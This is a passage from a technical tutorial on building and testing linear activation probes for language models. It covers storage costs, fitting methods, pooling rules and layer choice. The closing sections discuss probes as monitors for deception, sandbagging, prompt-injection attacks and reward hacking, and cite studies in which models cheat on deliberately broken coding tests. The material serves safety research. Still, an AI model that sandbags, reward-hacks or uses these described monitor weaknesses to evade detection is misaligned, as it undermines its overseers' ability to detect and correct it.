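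The extra time did not improve the score here. When Qwen3-8B labelled its own reasoning steps, the probe on activations scored 0.604 at finding errors in its reasoning, and the probe on attention weights and token scores got 0.559, where 1 is perfect.

The 4 hours also show that the actual time can far exceed the formula's estimate. Ni and colleagues limited Qwen3-8B's solutions to 256 tokens in training, so a forward pass over all of them should take about six minutes on an H100 at 400 teraflops. The 4 hours include fitting a probe with millions of parameters over five passes through the data, and probably a lot of time moving activations around.

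### Storing or recomputing

Fitting a probe uses the same activations many times. Researchers can save them once or run the model again whenever they need them. Let $c$ be the time to compute the activations, $w$ the time to write them to disk and $r$ the time to read them back. Using them $k$ times costs $kc$ if they are recomputed each time, and $c + w + kr$ if they are stored. Storing is faster when

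$$k > \frac{c + w}{c - r}$$

provided that reading is faster than computing. Take one layer of the 8B model and a disk that reads and writes 2 GB a second. Then $c$ is 200 seconds and $w$ and $r$ are about 20 each, so the threshold is 1.2 and storing pays off from the second use. For all 32 layers, reading takes 655 seconds, more than three times as long as computing the activations again. Storing would then never save time. With a disk five times as fast it would, from the fifth use onwards.

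This probably explains a disagreement between two groups that build probes for commercial models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) recommends storing activations on disk, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) recommend regenerating them during training. Kramár and colleagues' probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks, read a single layer of Google's Gemini. The other group's probes read several layers, which multiplies both the storage space and the loading time, and Kramár and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this difference.

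The Gemini team uses each activation 100,000 times for one probe design, because each training run makes 1,000 passes over the data and the team repeats the run from 100 random starting points. Running Gemini again for every use would be impractical.

Storing activations also means that the team needs machines large enough to run Gemini only while it computes them. It then trains probes on a small set of Google's TPU chips and evaluates them on ordinary processors. Counting only hours understates the saving, because an hour on a machine that can run a frontier model costs far more than an hour on one that can train a probe.

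Storing activations becomes more attractive than recomputing them as models get wider, because the computation in a layer grows with roughly the square of the width, while the space its activations need grows only linearly.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) compared storing activations with recomputing them. The library trains transcoders, simplified stand-ins for a model's feed-forward steps, and needs activations from every layer. Even with every layer stored, reading the activations was faster than recomputing them, and with enough reuse this saved more time than storing them had taken. This result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the worked example above. Disk speed, compression and how busy the chip is can each change which option is faster, so it is worth timing both on a few hundred texts.

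The question doesn't arise for a mean-difference direction, which requires only two averages. A program can keep a running total for each class while the model runs, then divide by the number of examples. For all 32 layers of the 8B model, the totals take up about 1 MB at 4 bytes per number. But if a researcher wants to correct a label or drop a bad example, the model has to run again.

### Why long texts are so expensive

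The activations from a 100,000-token text take up 819 MB at one layer of the 8B model, as much as those from 200 texts of 500 tokens. An H100's memory could hold the activations from fewer than 100 of the longer texts, even if it held nothing else.

Whether the training data fit in that memory matters most. The 41 GB from the worked example do fit, and reading them 1,000 times takes about 12 seconds. Reading them from the 2 GB-a-second disk on every pass would take nearly six hours in total, even though the arithmetic of fitting the probe would be the same.

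Kramár and colleagues found that training on long texts cost more than ten times as much for similar results, which they attribute to the limited speed at which hardware can move data. They could not load all the training activations at once, so they split each pass through the data into parts, mixed short and long texts in every part, and took data from each dataset in turn to keep the mixture constant. A purpose-built loading system improved their use of the chips about fivefold. Even the long texts used only for testing did not fit on one machine, so the team spread them over many ordinary processors.

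For their main experiments, they left long texts out of training and looked for pooling rules that would still work on them. They did this partly because they also ran an automated search for better probe designs, and including long texts would have required ten times the training compute for every design the search tried.

### Saving less

The simplest way to save storage is to keep only the activations for tokens in the detection mask. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception example, where the mask covers 7 of 56 tokens, this makes the file eight times smaller. The forward pass must still include all 56 tokens, since the earlier ones affect the activations inside the mask. But widening the mask later requires running the model again.

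Averaging the activations of each text before saving them shrinks the file by a factor of 500 in the worked example. For a linear probe that averages its token scores, this loses nothing. If $a_1, \dots, a_S$ are a text's activations and $\theta$ is the probe's direction, then

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \theta \cdot a_s = \theta \cdot \left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} a_s\right)$$

so the average of the scores equals the score of the average.

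Pooling rules other than averaging, such as taking the highest score, need each token's activations. Suppose a probe scores the four tokens of one text 0, 0, 0 and 8, and those of another 2, 2, 2 and 2. Both texts average 2, but their highest scores are 8 and 2. If only the average activation is saved, this probe can't tell the two texts apart. This matters most when the behaviour takes up a small part of a long text. In one of Kramár and colleagues' comparisons, a linear probe with averaging missed 30% of short attacks and every long one. Averaging is a reasonable choice for short replies or a first experiment, but a poor one for long transcripts.

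Gjølbye and colleagues saved activations for every tenth token at five evenly spaced layers, which still took up about 3 TB. Saving every token at every layer would have taken 56 to 128 times as much space, depending on the model. Their sampling suits a study of gradual change over thousands of tokens, but it would work much less well for a probe that looks for a single revealing word, because that word's activations would be missing nine times out of ten.

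Saving fewer layers risks leaving out the best one. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear probes at every layer of six models, on six datasets with labels such as sarcastic or hateful. Averaged over models and datasets, accuracy was 86.6% at the layer that did best on validation data and 81.9% across all layers, so picking a layer at random would lose nearly 5 points on average. The gap was larger in some cases, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B on a dataset of true and false factual statements, where accuracy was 80.0% against 68.8%.

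Choosing the layer on a small sample avoids most of this risk. Averaged activations from all 32 layers for 1,000 texts take only 262 MB on the 8B model. Researchers can fit a probe at each layer, find the range of layers that works best, and save every token's activations only for that range. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by testing on held-out parts of their training data. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through the model. The best layer for averages may not be best for another pooling rule, so two or three neighbouring layers are worth keeping if there is room.

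Compression keeps all the tokens and layers but stores each number less precisely. Draye and colleagues convert activations to 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, which take up one byte each. The software divides every number by a scale factor and rounds the result. With a scale factor of 0.1, 2.53 becomes 25, which is converted back to 2.5 on loading. An ordinary compression program can then shrink the file further.

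The combination made files up to 3.6 times smaller, with an error of 12.5% in the restored activations. Draye and colleagues also report reducing the activations for 300 million tokens of Llama-3.2-1B from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. That is a factor of about 5, which is more than the stated maximum of 3.6. The 20 TB figure matches the storage formula, which gives 19.7 TB for 300 million tokens, 16 layers, a width of 2,048 and 2 bytes per number.

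An error of 12.5% could have little effect on a linear probe, because the probe's score adds up thousands of products and random rounding errors partly cancel in the sum. Rounding errors matter more when a few entries are much larger than the rest. Draye and colleagues use one scale factor per layer, so if the largest entry at a layer is 127, the scale factor has to be at least 1 and an entry of 0.4 is rounded to 0. A probe that relied on many small entries would lose part of its signal. Their library trains transcoders, so their error figure doesn't show how much compression would affect a probe. A researcher can check this by fitting the same probe to compressed and uncompressed activations from a small sample.

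Compression is probably worth trying only after other ways to reduce storage. Compressing a 6.6 TB file by a factor of 3.6 is useful, but storing one layer instead of 80 shrinks it by a factor of 80.

### Labels and fitting

Labelling can easily cost more than computing. Ni and colleagues paid about $200 per model, or 0.6 cents per solution, to have a larger language model judge the steps of 32,000 solutions. Their 4 hours of chip time would cost $12 at an assumed $3 an hour. At the same rates, labelling the 10,000 texts of the worked example would cost about $63, and the forward pass on the 8B model would cost 17 cents.

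The price depends on how much text the judge processes and how often. For models that write long reasoning without marked steps, Ni and colleagues treated each sentence as a step and called the judge separately for each one. To save money, they replaced the paid service with an open model on their own machines. Bakker and Louizos needed only one safe-or-unsafe label per reply. Llama Guard has 8 billion parameters and gives this label in a few tokens, so labelling a reply takes roughly as much compute as another forward pass through an 8B model. McKenzie and colleagues labelled each of their datasets in a few minutes through OpenAI's service, while generating their training texts took about three hours.

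Fitting a linear probe to one averaged activation per text takes very little compute. Each pass over $n$ examples takes about $4nd$ operations, half to compute the scores and half to compute the update to the direction. For 10,000 texts and a width of 4,096, that is $1.6 \times 10^8$ operations. A thousand passes take $1.6 \times 10^{11}$, the same number the 8B model uses to process about ten tokens.

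Probes that use every token take longer to train, mainly because there is much more data to move. McKenzie and colleagues needed up to two hours on one Nvidia A100 to train probes on stored activations. That is still a modest requirement, since the GPU's 40 GB of memory could not have held the 70B model that produced the activations.

Fitting time starts to matter when there are many probes. To test whether their probes' directions were stable, Gao and colleagues refitted the probes 20 times at each of 768 layers, each time leaving out a random fifth of the training data. This required 15,360 refits for each method, and their own method also tries several settings in each refit. They report that their method takes substantially less computation to train than more elaborate alternatives. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 86.6%, against 86.4% for xRFM, a more complex method that can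 also learn curved boundaries between classes.

Work that never appears in the results may be the largest item in a project's budget. McKenzie and colleagues spent about $7,000 on computing, including failed experiments, relabelled datasets and debugging. Debugging cost the most when they fine-tuned whole language models to compare with their probes. A budget that applied the formulas to one successful run would have missed nearly all of this spending.

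## Fitting the probe

A linear probe gives an activation $a$ the score $\theta \cdot a + b$, where $\theta$ is a direction and $b$ is a constant that sets the zero point. Fitting the probe means computing $\theta$ and $b$ from the labelled examples. The common methods differ mainly in how they handle variation unrelated to the behaviour. This matters because an activation usually has more entries than there are examples, so a flexible method can separate the training texts perfectly using accidental patterns.

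For now, assume that each text has just one activation, such as the one at its last token.

### The mean difference

Let $\mu_1$ be the average activation of the texts with the behaviour and $\mu_0$ the average of those without it. The simplest direction is

$$\theta = \Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The threshold usually lies halfway between the two averages, so $b = -\Delta\mu \cdot (\mu_1 + \mu_0)/2$. The method has no settings to tune.

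This is the best direction if the activations are normally distributed and both classes vary by the same amount in every direction. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, such as those related to topic or language.

The averages also contain sampling noise. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries, each with a variance of 1 within a class, and the true class averages are 4 apart. With 500 examples per class, the noise in $\Delta\mu$ has a length of about $\sqrt{4{,}096 \times (1/500 + 1/500)} = 4.05$, so the estimated direction is about 45 degrees from the true one. The probe still keeps 70% of the separation between the classes, enough for an AUROC of 0.98. With 50 examples per class, its AUROC would be about 0.80.

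### The Fisher discriminant

The Fisher discriminant takes into account how much the activations vary within each class:

$$\theta = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies among texts of the same class and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to noisy entries.

In an example where activations have two entries, the class means differ by (2, 1). Within each class, the entries are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The first entry differs more between the classes, but it is also much noisier.

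Scoring with the mean-difference direction (2, 1) puts the average scores of the two classes $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$ apart. The variance of the scores within a class is $2^2 \times 4 + 1^2 \times 0.25 = 16.25$. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the separation, $d' = 5/\sqrt{16.25} = 1.24$. If the scores are normally distributed, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The AUROC is therefore 0.81.

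The Fisher direction is $(2/4,\ 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)$. The gap is again 5, but the variance is now $0.5^2 \times 4 + 4^2 \times 0.25 = 5$, so $d'$ is 2.24 and the AUROC is 0.94. The two directions are about 56 degrees apart.

When entries are correlated, the Fisher direction can give weight to an entry that contains no information about the behaviour. Suppose one entry reflects deception plus the length of the text, and another reflects only length. If honest and deceptive texts are equally long on average, the mean difference is (1, 0). The Fisher direction is proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first removes the variation due to length. Half of this probe's weight is therefore on the length entry, which is one reason why a direction that detects a behaviour well may be a poor choice for steering.

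If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, no score has a higher AUROC than the Fisher discriminant. But this guarantee requires the true $\Sigma$, which has more than 8 million distinct values when the activation vectors have 4,096 entries. An estimate from 1,000 texts has no inverse, because at least 3,098 independent directions show no variation within either class.

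Adding a tiny number to the diagonal of a singular within-class covariance matrix makes it invertible, but the resulting direction is close to the part of $\Delta\mu$ along which the training texts within each class don't vary. All positive training texts get nearly the same score, and so do all negative ones, so the probe looks perfect in training. New texts do vary along that direction, and the training data give no estimate of how much.

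### Between the two

A single formula connects the Fisher discriminant with the mean difference:

$$\theta_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, so $\lambda$ adds the same amount to the variance in every direction. When $\lambda$ is 0 and $\Sigma$ has an inverse, this is the Fisher discriminant. When $\lambda$ is very large, the differences in variance hardly matter, and the direction approaches the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example:

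| $\lambda$ | Direction, before rescaling | Angle from mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher) | (0.5, 4) | 56° | 0.94 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.8) | 37° | 0.90 |
| 10 | (0.14, 0.10) | 8° | 0.83 |
| very large | towards (2, 1) | 0° | 0.81 |

The Fisher discriminant is best here because the example assumes the variances are known exactly. With estimated variances, the best $\lambda$ is usually larger.

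Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested 13 values of $\lambda$ and the mean difference itself on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted truthfulness probes to 2,944 true and false answers, and sentiment probes to 1,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. They expressed $\lambda$ as a multiple of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per entry. Because $\tau$ was about 0.01 in Llama and several thousand in Gemma, a fixed value such as $\lambda = 1$ would have a strong effect in Llama and a negligible one in Gemma.

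The best value was between $\tau$ and $3\tau$ in all six combinations of model and concept. With that value, AUROC on new questions and reviews was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the gap is due to the directions alone. But the truthfulness probes were trained and tested on the same benchmark, so some of the advantage may come from patterns specific to it.

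### Regularised logistic regression

Most researchers fit probes by logistic regression, which converts a score into a probability and adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ until the labelled examples are as probable as possible. With labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1 and $n$ examples, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i(\theta \cdot a_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first part is the loss, which is large when the probe confidently mislabels an example. The second is a ridge penalty of strength $\rho$, which discourages large weights.

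Logistic regression assumes only that the log-odds of the behaviour rise linearly with the score, so the activations don't have to be normally distributed. If they are normal with equal covariance in both classes, logistic regression has the same ideal direction as the Fisher discriminant, but it doesn't require estimating the covariance matrix first.

The probe needs the penalty. Suppose one positive example has an activation of 1 and one negative example has −1. With no penalty and $b = 0$, the loss is 0.31 when $\theta$ is 1, 0.007 when it is 5 and 0.00005 when it is 10. The loss keeps falling as $\theta$ grows, so no value of $\theta$ minimises it. The same thing happens in thousands of dimensions whenever some direction separates the training examples perfectly.

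Perfect separation is normal with activations. Gao and colleagues tested 28 layers on each of six datasets and found it in 152 of 168 cases. They treat this as a rough diagnosis, since some of the fits had not fully converged. Perfect separation is only weak evidence that a layer represents the behaviour, because with 4,096 entries and 1,000 texts, a linear classifier can nearly always fit even random labels.

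When the training data are separable and the penalty is close to zero, the direction depends only on the examples closest to the boundary between the classes, so a few mislabelled or odd texts can change it a lot. A stronger penalty spreads the influence over more examples. As the penalty grows, the direction approaches the difference between the class means of the activations, as they were given to the regression.

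### Standardising the activations

The penalty applies equally to all weights, so the scale of each entry matters. An entry with large values can affect the score through a small weight, which the penalty barely restrains. Researchers therefore usually standardise activations before fitting, by subtracting each entry's mean $m_j$ and dividing by its standard deviation $s_j$. They calculate both from the training texts only, because including the test texts would leak information about them into the probe.

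To use the probe on ordinary activations, they have to undo the scaling:

$$\theta_j = \frac{w_j}{s_j}, \qquad b = b' - \sum_j \theta_j m_j$$

where $w_j$ and $b'$ are the weights and constant fitted to the standardised activations. If the weights are (1, 2) and the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, the direction is (0.5, 4). Forgetting this step gives a probe that points the wrong way.

Standardising also changes the direction that the probe approaches under a strong penalty. In the two-dimensional example with equally many texts per class, the overall variances are 5 and 0.5, because they include the gap between the classes. The mean difference of the standardised activations, converted back to weights on the original activations, is proportional to $(2/5,\ 1/0.5) = (0.4, 2)$, with an AUROC of 0.94. Standardising alone gives nearly all of the Fisher discriminant's benefit here, but only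 because the entries are uncorrelated.

### How much tuning the penalty helps

RAPTOR, the method of Gao and colleagues, fits ridge logistic regression on standardised activations and chooses the penalty separately for each model, layer and dataset. It tries 100 values of $\rho$, from $10{,}000/n$ down to $0.01/n$, and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy, choosing the strongest penalty if there is a tie. It then refits the probe on the combined training and validation data.

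Gao and colleagues compared it with the same regression at a fixed penalty of $1/n$, and with the mean difference using a threshold halfway between the classes. These are the average accuracies over six models and six datasets:

| Method | Best layer | Average over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned penalty (RAPTOR) | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| Fixed penalty | 83.6% | 78.3% |
| Mean difference | 82.7% | 74.7% |

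Most of logistic regression's advantage over the mean difference came from tuning. With a fixed penalty, it was less than one point better at the best layer.

The benefit of tuning the penalty depended heavily on the task. On a dataset of hateful posts, Llama-3.1-8B's best-layer accuracy was 77.0% with a tuned penalty, 69.8% with the fixed penalty and 70.7% with the mean difference. On true and false statements about cities, the fixed penalty did slightly better, with 99.8% against 99.5% for the tuned one. Tuning probably matters most where the classes overlap and a weak penalty lets the probe fit noise in individual examples.

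The mean difference does have one clear advantage, its stability. When Gao and colleagues repeatedly left out a random fifth of the data, its direction changed less on average than RAPTOR's. RAPTOR's direction was more stable than the fixed-penalty one, with a median cosine similarity between refits of 0.90 against 0.81. With few examples, it makes sense to fit both a mean difference and a tuned logistic probe, and to be suspicious if the logistic probe does much better than the mean difference on the training texts but not on held-out ones.

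### From many tokens to one score

A text usually has many activations inside the detection mask, so the probe needs a pooling rule. Let $z_s = \theta \cdot a_s$ be the score of token $s$ in a text of $S$ tokens. This table applies the main rules to two texts of four tokens, one with scores of 0, 8, 0 and 0 and the other with 2, 2, 2 and 2:

| Pooling rule | Formula | 0, 8, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Suits |
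|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | $z_S$ | 0 | 2 | a short answer that is complete at its end |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{S}\sum_s z_s$ | 2 | 2 | behaviour spread over a short text |
| Maximum | $\max_s z_s$ | 8 | 2 | a single revealing word in a short text |
| Rolling windows of $T$ tokens | $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} z_{i+t}$ | 4 (for $T = 2$) | 2 | a revealing phrase or sentence in a long text |
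| Softmax with temperature $\phi$ | $\frac{\sum_s e^{z_s/\phi} z_s}{\sum_s e^{z_s/\phi}}$ | 5.0 (for $\phi = 5$) | 2 | a compromise between mean and maximum |
| Learned attention | $\frac{\sum_s e^{q \cdot a_s}\,(v \cdot a_s)}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot a_s}}$ | depends on $q$ | 2 | relevant tokens that differ from text to text |

Learned attention uses two directions. The value direction $v$ scores each token for the behaviour, and the query direction $q$ determines how much that token counts. The table assumes the token scores come from $v$.

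Having two directions helps when a token matters without being a sign of the behaviour itself, but it can also cause errors. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" scored high for stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes. The probe classified another request as high-stakes because of the word "emergency" in "emergency exit doors", and removing that word reversed the classification.

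Studies disagree about how well probes on the last token work. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe for each of the six rules and found that the last-token probe was consistently poor at detecting high stakes. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with small differences between them, and mean pooling was best when training data were scarce. But in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on truthfulness, the last token beat the mean by 0.007 to 0.016 AUROC and the maximum by 0.05 to 0.10.

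Differences between the texts probably explain much of this. Each of Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness texts is a question and a short answer, so the model has read the whole claim by the last token. In a long conversation, the sentence that makes it high-stakes may come long before the last token. For sentiment, which runs through a whole review, the mean was slightly better than the last token in all three models, although the differences were not statistically significant.

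Their result for maximum pooling is weaker evidence because they fitted the direction to last-token activations and then applied it to every token, where activations may have different averages and variances. The result shows that a direction fitted for one pooling rule can work badly with another, but it doesn't show that maximum pooling is itself a poor choice. It is safest to train and test with the same rule.

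### Pooling in long texts

In a long text, the mean can hide a few high-scoring tokens, while the maximum is more likely to cause a false alarm. If 100 tokens of a 100,000-token text score 8 and the rest score 0, the maximum is 8 but the mean is only 0.008. With the maximum, a harmless text is flagged if any of its tokens scores above the threshold. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, independently of the others, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, and one of a million tokens has a 63% chance.

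Kramár and colleagues found both problems in their probes for detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini. They trained the probes and set the thresholds on short texts, then tested them on both short and long texts. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
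| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The two linear probes have the same direction, so the difference between them comes from pooling and the threshold that goes with it. The moving average gives half its weight to the current token's score and half to the previous average:

$$E_s = 0.5\,z_s + 0.5\,E_{s-1}$$

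The text's score is the largest $E_s$. This rule found nearly all the long attacks but raised 27 times as many false alarms on long harmless prompts. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8% for the mean.

Ordinary attention missed most attacks in long texts because its weights add up to 1 over the whole text, which leaves little weight for a short attack among hundreds of thousands of tokens. The last probe in the table applies attention separately within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest score, so text outside a window can't dilute that window's score. Learned attention within windows seems a good choice for long texts, at least when there is enough data to train it.

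### Where a probe stops being linear

A probe is strictly linear if its score for a text is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fixed in advance. Last-token and mean pooling meet this definition. Maximum and rolling-window pooling don't, because which tokens count depends on their scores. For example, the token scores (8, 0) and (0, 8) each have a maximum of 8. Their sum, (8, 8), also has a maximum of 8, whereas a linear score would be 16. Probes with maximum or rolling-window pooling are still usually called linear because they score each token with a single direction. Softmax and attention pooling depart further from the definition because the weight of every token depends on its activation.

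The important change comes when a probe transforms each activation with a small neural network before scoring it:

$$f(a) = v \cdot \text{ReLU}(Aa)$$

Here $A$ is a learned matrix and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The effect of changing one entry of $a$ now depends on the other entries, so no single direction describes what the probe detects. Kramár and colleagues' attention probes, including the one with rolling windows, contain a network of this kind. They are useful as monitors, but they give no single direction to add to the model's activations.

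### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually choose the layer by cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they divide the training examples into five groups, fit the probe on four and test it on the fifth. They do this five times, so that each group is the test group once, and average the results. They repeat the process for every layer.

Both texts of a contrastive pair must be in the same group, along with any other texts made from the same fact, question or scenario. Otherwise the probe is tested on material that overlaps with its training data. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, keep all answers to the same question on one side of a split.

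Gao and colleagues compared RAPTOR with a more complex method, xRFM, on a dataset of true and false statements. RAPTOR led by 1.94 percentage points when they split the statements at random, but by only 0.01 points when they kept all statements about the same subject on the same side of the split.

Surprisingly, both methods became more accurate with the stricter split. This may be because a random split often puts the true version of a fact in the training data and the false version in the test data. The two have similar activations but opposite labels, so a probe that partly memorised the subject would get the test example wrong. Splitting pairs between training and test data can therefore make a probe look either worse or better than it is.

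The exact layer often matters little once it is deep enough. Sadeghi and Becker fitted probes at ten depths, from one-eighth to seven-eighths of the way through each model. From three-eighths onwards, AUROC for a given model and concept varied by at most 0.04. At one-eighth it was as much as 0.29 lower than at the best layer. McKenzie and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B, where accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then declined slowly.

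Small differences in accuracy between neighbouring layers are often noise. With 200 validation texts and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/200}$, or 2.1 percentage points. The best score among 32 layers is also partly luck, so the final accuracy has to be measured on texts that weren't used to choose the layer. A layer near the middle of the model is a reasonable default when there are too few examples to choose reliably.

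### Combining layers

A probe can also use several layers at once. Joining all 32 activations of Llama-3.1-8B into one long vector makes overfitting more likely. A more economical method fits a direction $\theta_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$, and then fits a second linear model to the 32 resulting scores:

$$f = \sum_{\ell=1}^{32} u_\ell\,(\theta_\ell \cdot a_\ell) + b$$

The second step learns only 32 weights $u_\ell$ and a constant, and the combined probe is still linear. This step works best on scores from texts that the first step did not use, because layer probes that overfit will look perfect on their own training texts.

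Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, compared this approach with the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, on four tests related to hallucination, in which a model makes things up. With linear regression for both steps, the accuracies were:

| Test | Best single layer | All layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers to questions | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| General hallucinations, with directions learned from question answering | 78.6% | 84.0% |
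| Passages with at least one hallucination | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Six types of query that tend to cause hallucinations | 68.6% | 63.7% |

The differences on the last two tests are smaller than the reported margins of error, which range from about 4 to 9 points. Logistic regression gave the same pattern, with gains on the first three tests and a small loss on the fourth. The largest gain was again on general hallucinations (from 71.0% to 81.8%). Combining layers therefore seems to help sometimes, but it requires storing activations from every layer.

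Combining layers helps more when they make different mistakes. Suppose two layers each separate the classes with $d' = 1$, an AUROC of 0.76. If their errors are independent, adding their scores raises the AUROC to 0.84. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it rises only to 0.77. Neighbouring layers are likely to have highly correlated errors because each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a few layers spread across the model may do nearly as well as all of them.

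### Random seeds

Refitting a mean-difference or Fisher discriminant probe on the same data gives the same direction each time. Ridge logistic regression does too if it runs until it converges, because its objective has a single minimum. Attention probes and neural network probes start from random weights and can end up with different solutions, so researchers train them several times with different seeds. McKenzie and colleagues used three seeds per probe.

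Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. Choosing the best seed lowered their weighted error on test data by a median of 0.003 compared with a typical seed. Changing from a mean-pooled linear probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039, so time is much better spent on improving the pooling rule than on extra seeds.

### The procedure step by step

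1. Set aside a final test set. Divide the remaining examples into five groups, keeping pairs and other related texts together.
2. Choose a pooling rule that suits the behaviour and the length of the texts the probe will monitor. Start with the mean for short replies and rolling windows for long transcripts.
3. For each layer, take four groups as training data. Calculate each entry's mean and standard deviation from them, and standardise all five groups with those values.
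4. Fit a mean difference as a baseline. Then fit ridge logistic regression with a range of penalties, from strong to weak.
5. Compute the AUROC on the fifth group. Repeat until each group has been the test group once, and average the five results.
6. Choose the layer and penalty with the best average. If several are about equally good, take the strongest penalty and a layer whose neighbours also do well.
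7. Refit the probe on all five groups. If the penalty is added to an average loss, as in the formula above, multiply $\rho$ by the number of examples used in each earlier fit and divide by the new total, so that the larger dataset doesn't make the penalty relatively stronger.
8. Convert the weights back to the original scale of the activations.
9. If the probe uses attention or a neural network, train it with several seeds, choose one on validation data, and report how much the results vary.
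10. Set the threshold on validation data according to the cost of each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.
11. Score the final test set once, without changing the probe afterwards.

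## Testing the probe on unfamiliar data

When the test texts come from the same source as the training texts, near-perfect scores are normal and are weak evidence that a probe will work on other data. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the remaining 20%. AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. They also tested the standard honest-or-dishonest probe, which had not been trained on any of these datasets. It scored 0.984 on a dataset of lies the model was instructed to tell, but only 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on questions that pressure the model to contradict facts it knows.

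The activations contain enough information to separate the two classes in nearly every dataset, but the same-source scores can't show whether that information has anything to do with deception.

### How much same-source tests overstate

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how well probes for malicious prompts work on unfamiliar data, using 105,000 texts from 18 datasets. Malicious prompts include requests for harmful help and hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation on Llama-3.1-8B gave an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out. AUROC fell to 0.912, and it fell by 0.08 to 0.165 in three other models.

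Cross-validation can be this misleading because datasets are easy to recognise. A separate classifier, given only a text's activation, identified its dataset 89% of the time. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so a probe can label these texts correctly just by recognising the dataset. This explains only part of the gap, which was still 12.5 percentage points on datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes.

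Results also varied widely around the average. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. On a third, which contains only attacks on AI agents, the probe caught 99% of them with Llama-3.1-8B's activations and none with Qwen-3.5-2B's. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify the dataset. None closed the gap, and removing those directions made the probe slightly worse, probably because they overlap with the directions that distinguish attacks.

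*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports an even wider range for probes that detect malicious inputs. Accuracy was above 98% on familiar data and 15 to 99 percentage points lower on unfamiliar data. If accuracy is near zero on a test set with both malicious and harmless inputs, the probe must be ranking them the wrong way round. On a test set with only malicious inputs, the ranking may be fine and the threshold too high.

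### Building a test that differs from training

A good test set differs from the training data in several ways that matter for the intended use. Kramár and colleagues built such a test set for probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. They trained on ordinary prompts from one Google product and tested on prompts from another. They set the threshold on prompts that had nothing to do with coding, then tested on coding prompts, which look more like cyberattack requests. They also tested on very long prompts and on harmless questions about security, such as how a well-known data breach happened. A probe that merely recognises the topic would flag those questions.

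The subject matter can also change between training and test data, as in Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy test on arithmetic. Who wrote the texts can change as well, and Lin and colleagues' sandbagging detectors had learned to use that as their cue.

Tests of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task, often change the model. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained its monitor on two versions of each model, one fine-tuned only on reward hacking and the other only on ordinary instructions. It then tested the monitor on versions fine-tuned on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking. These mixtures are closer to a real case, where a model might cheat only occasionally. But all the examples of reward hacking came from the same dataset, so the design doesn't test whether the monitor can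 detect a different kind of cheating, only whether it works when the amount changes.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used much more realistic data, consisting of 103 transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working on coding tasks. Many of the tasks had deliberately broken tests that only a cheating solution could pass. The transcripts averaged about 80,000 tokens, and 42 ended in a successful hack. The negatives were passages in which the model considered cheating and explicitly declined.

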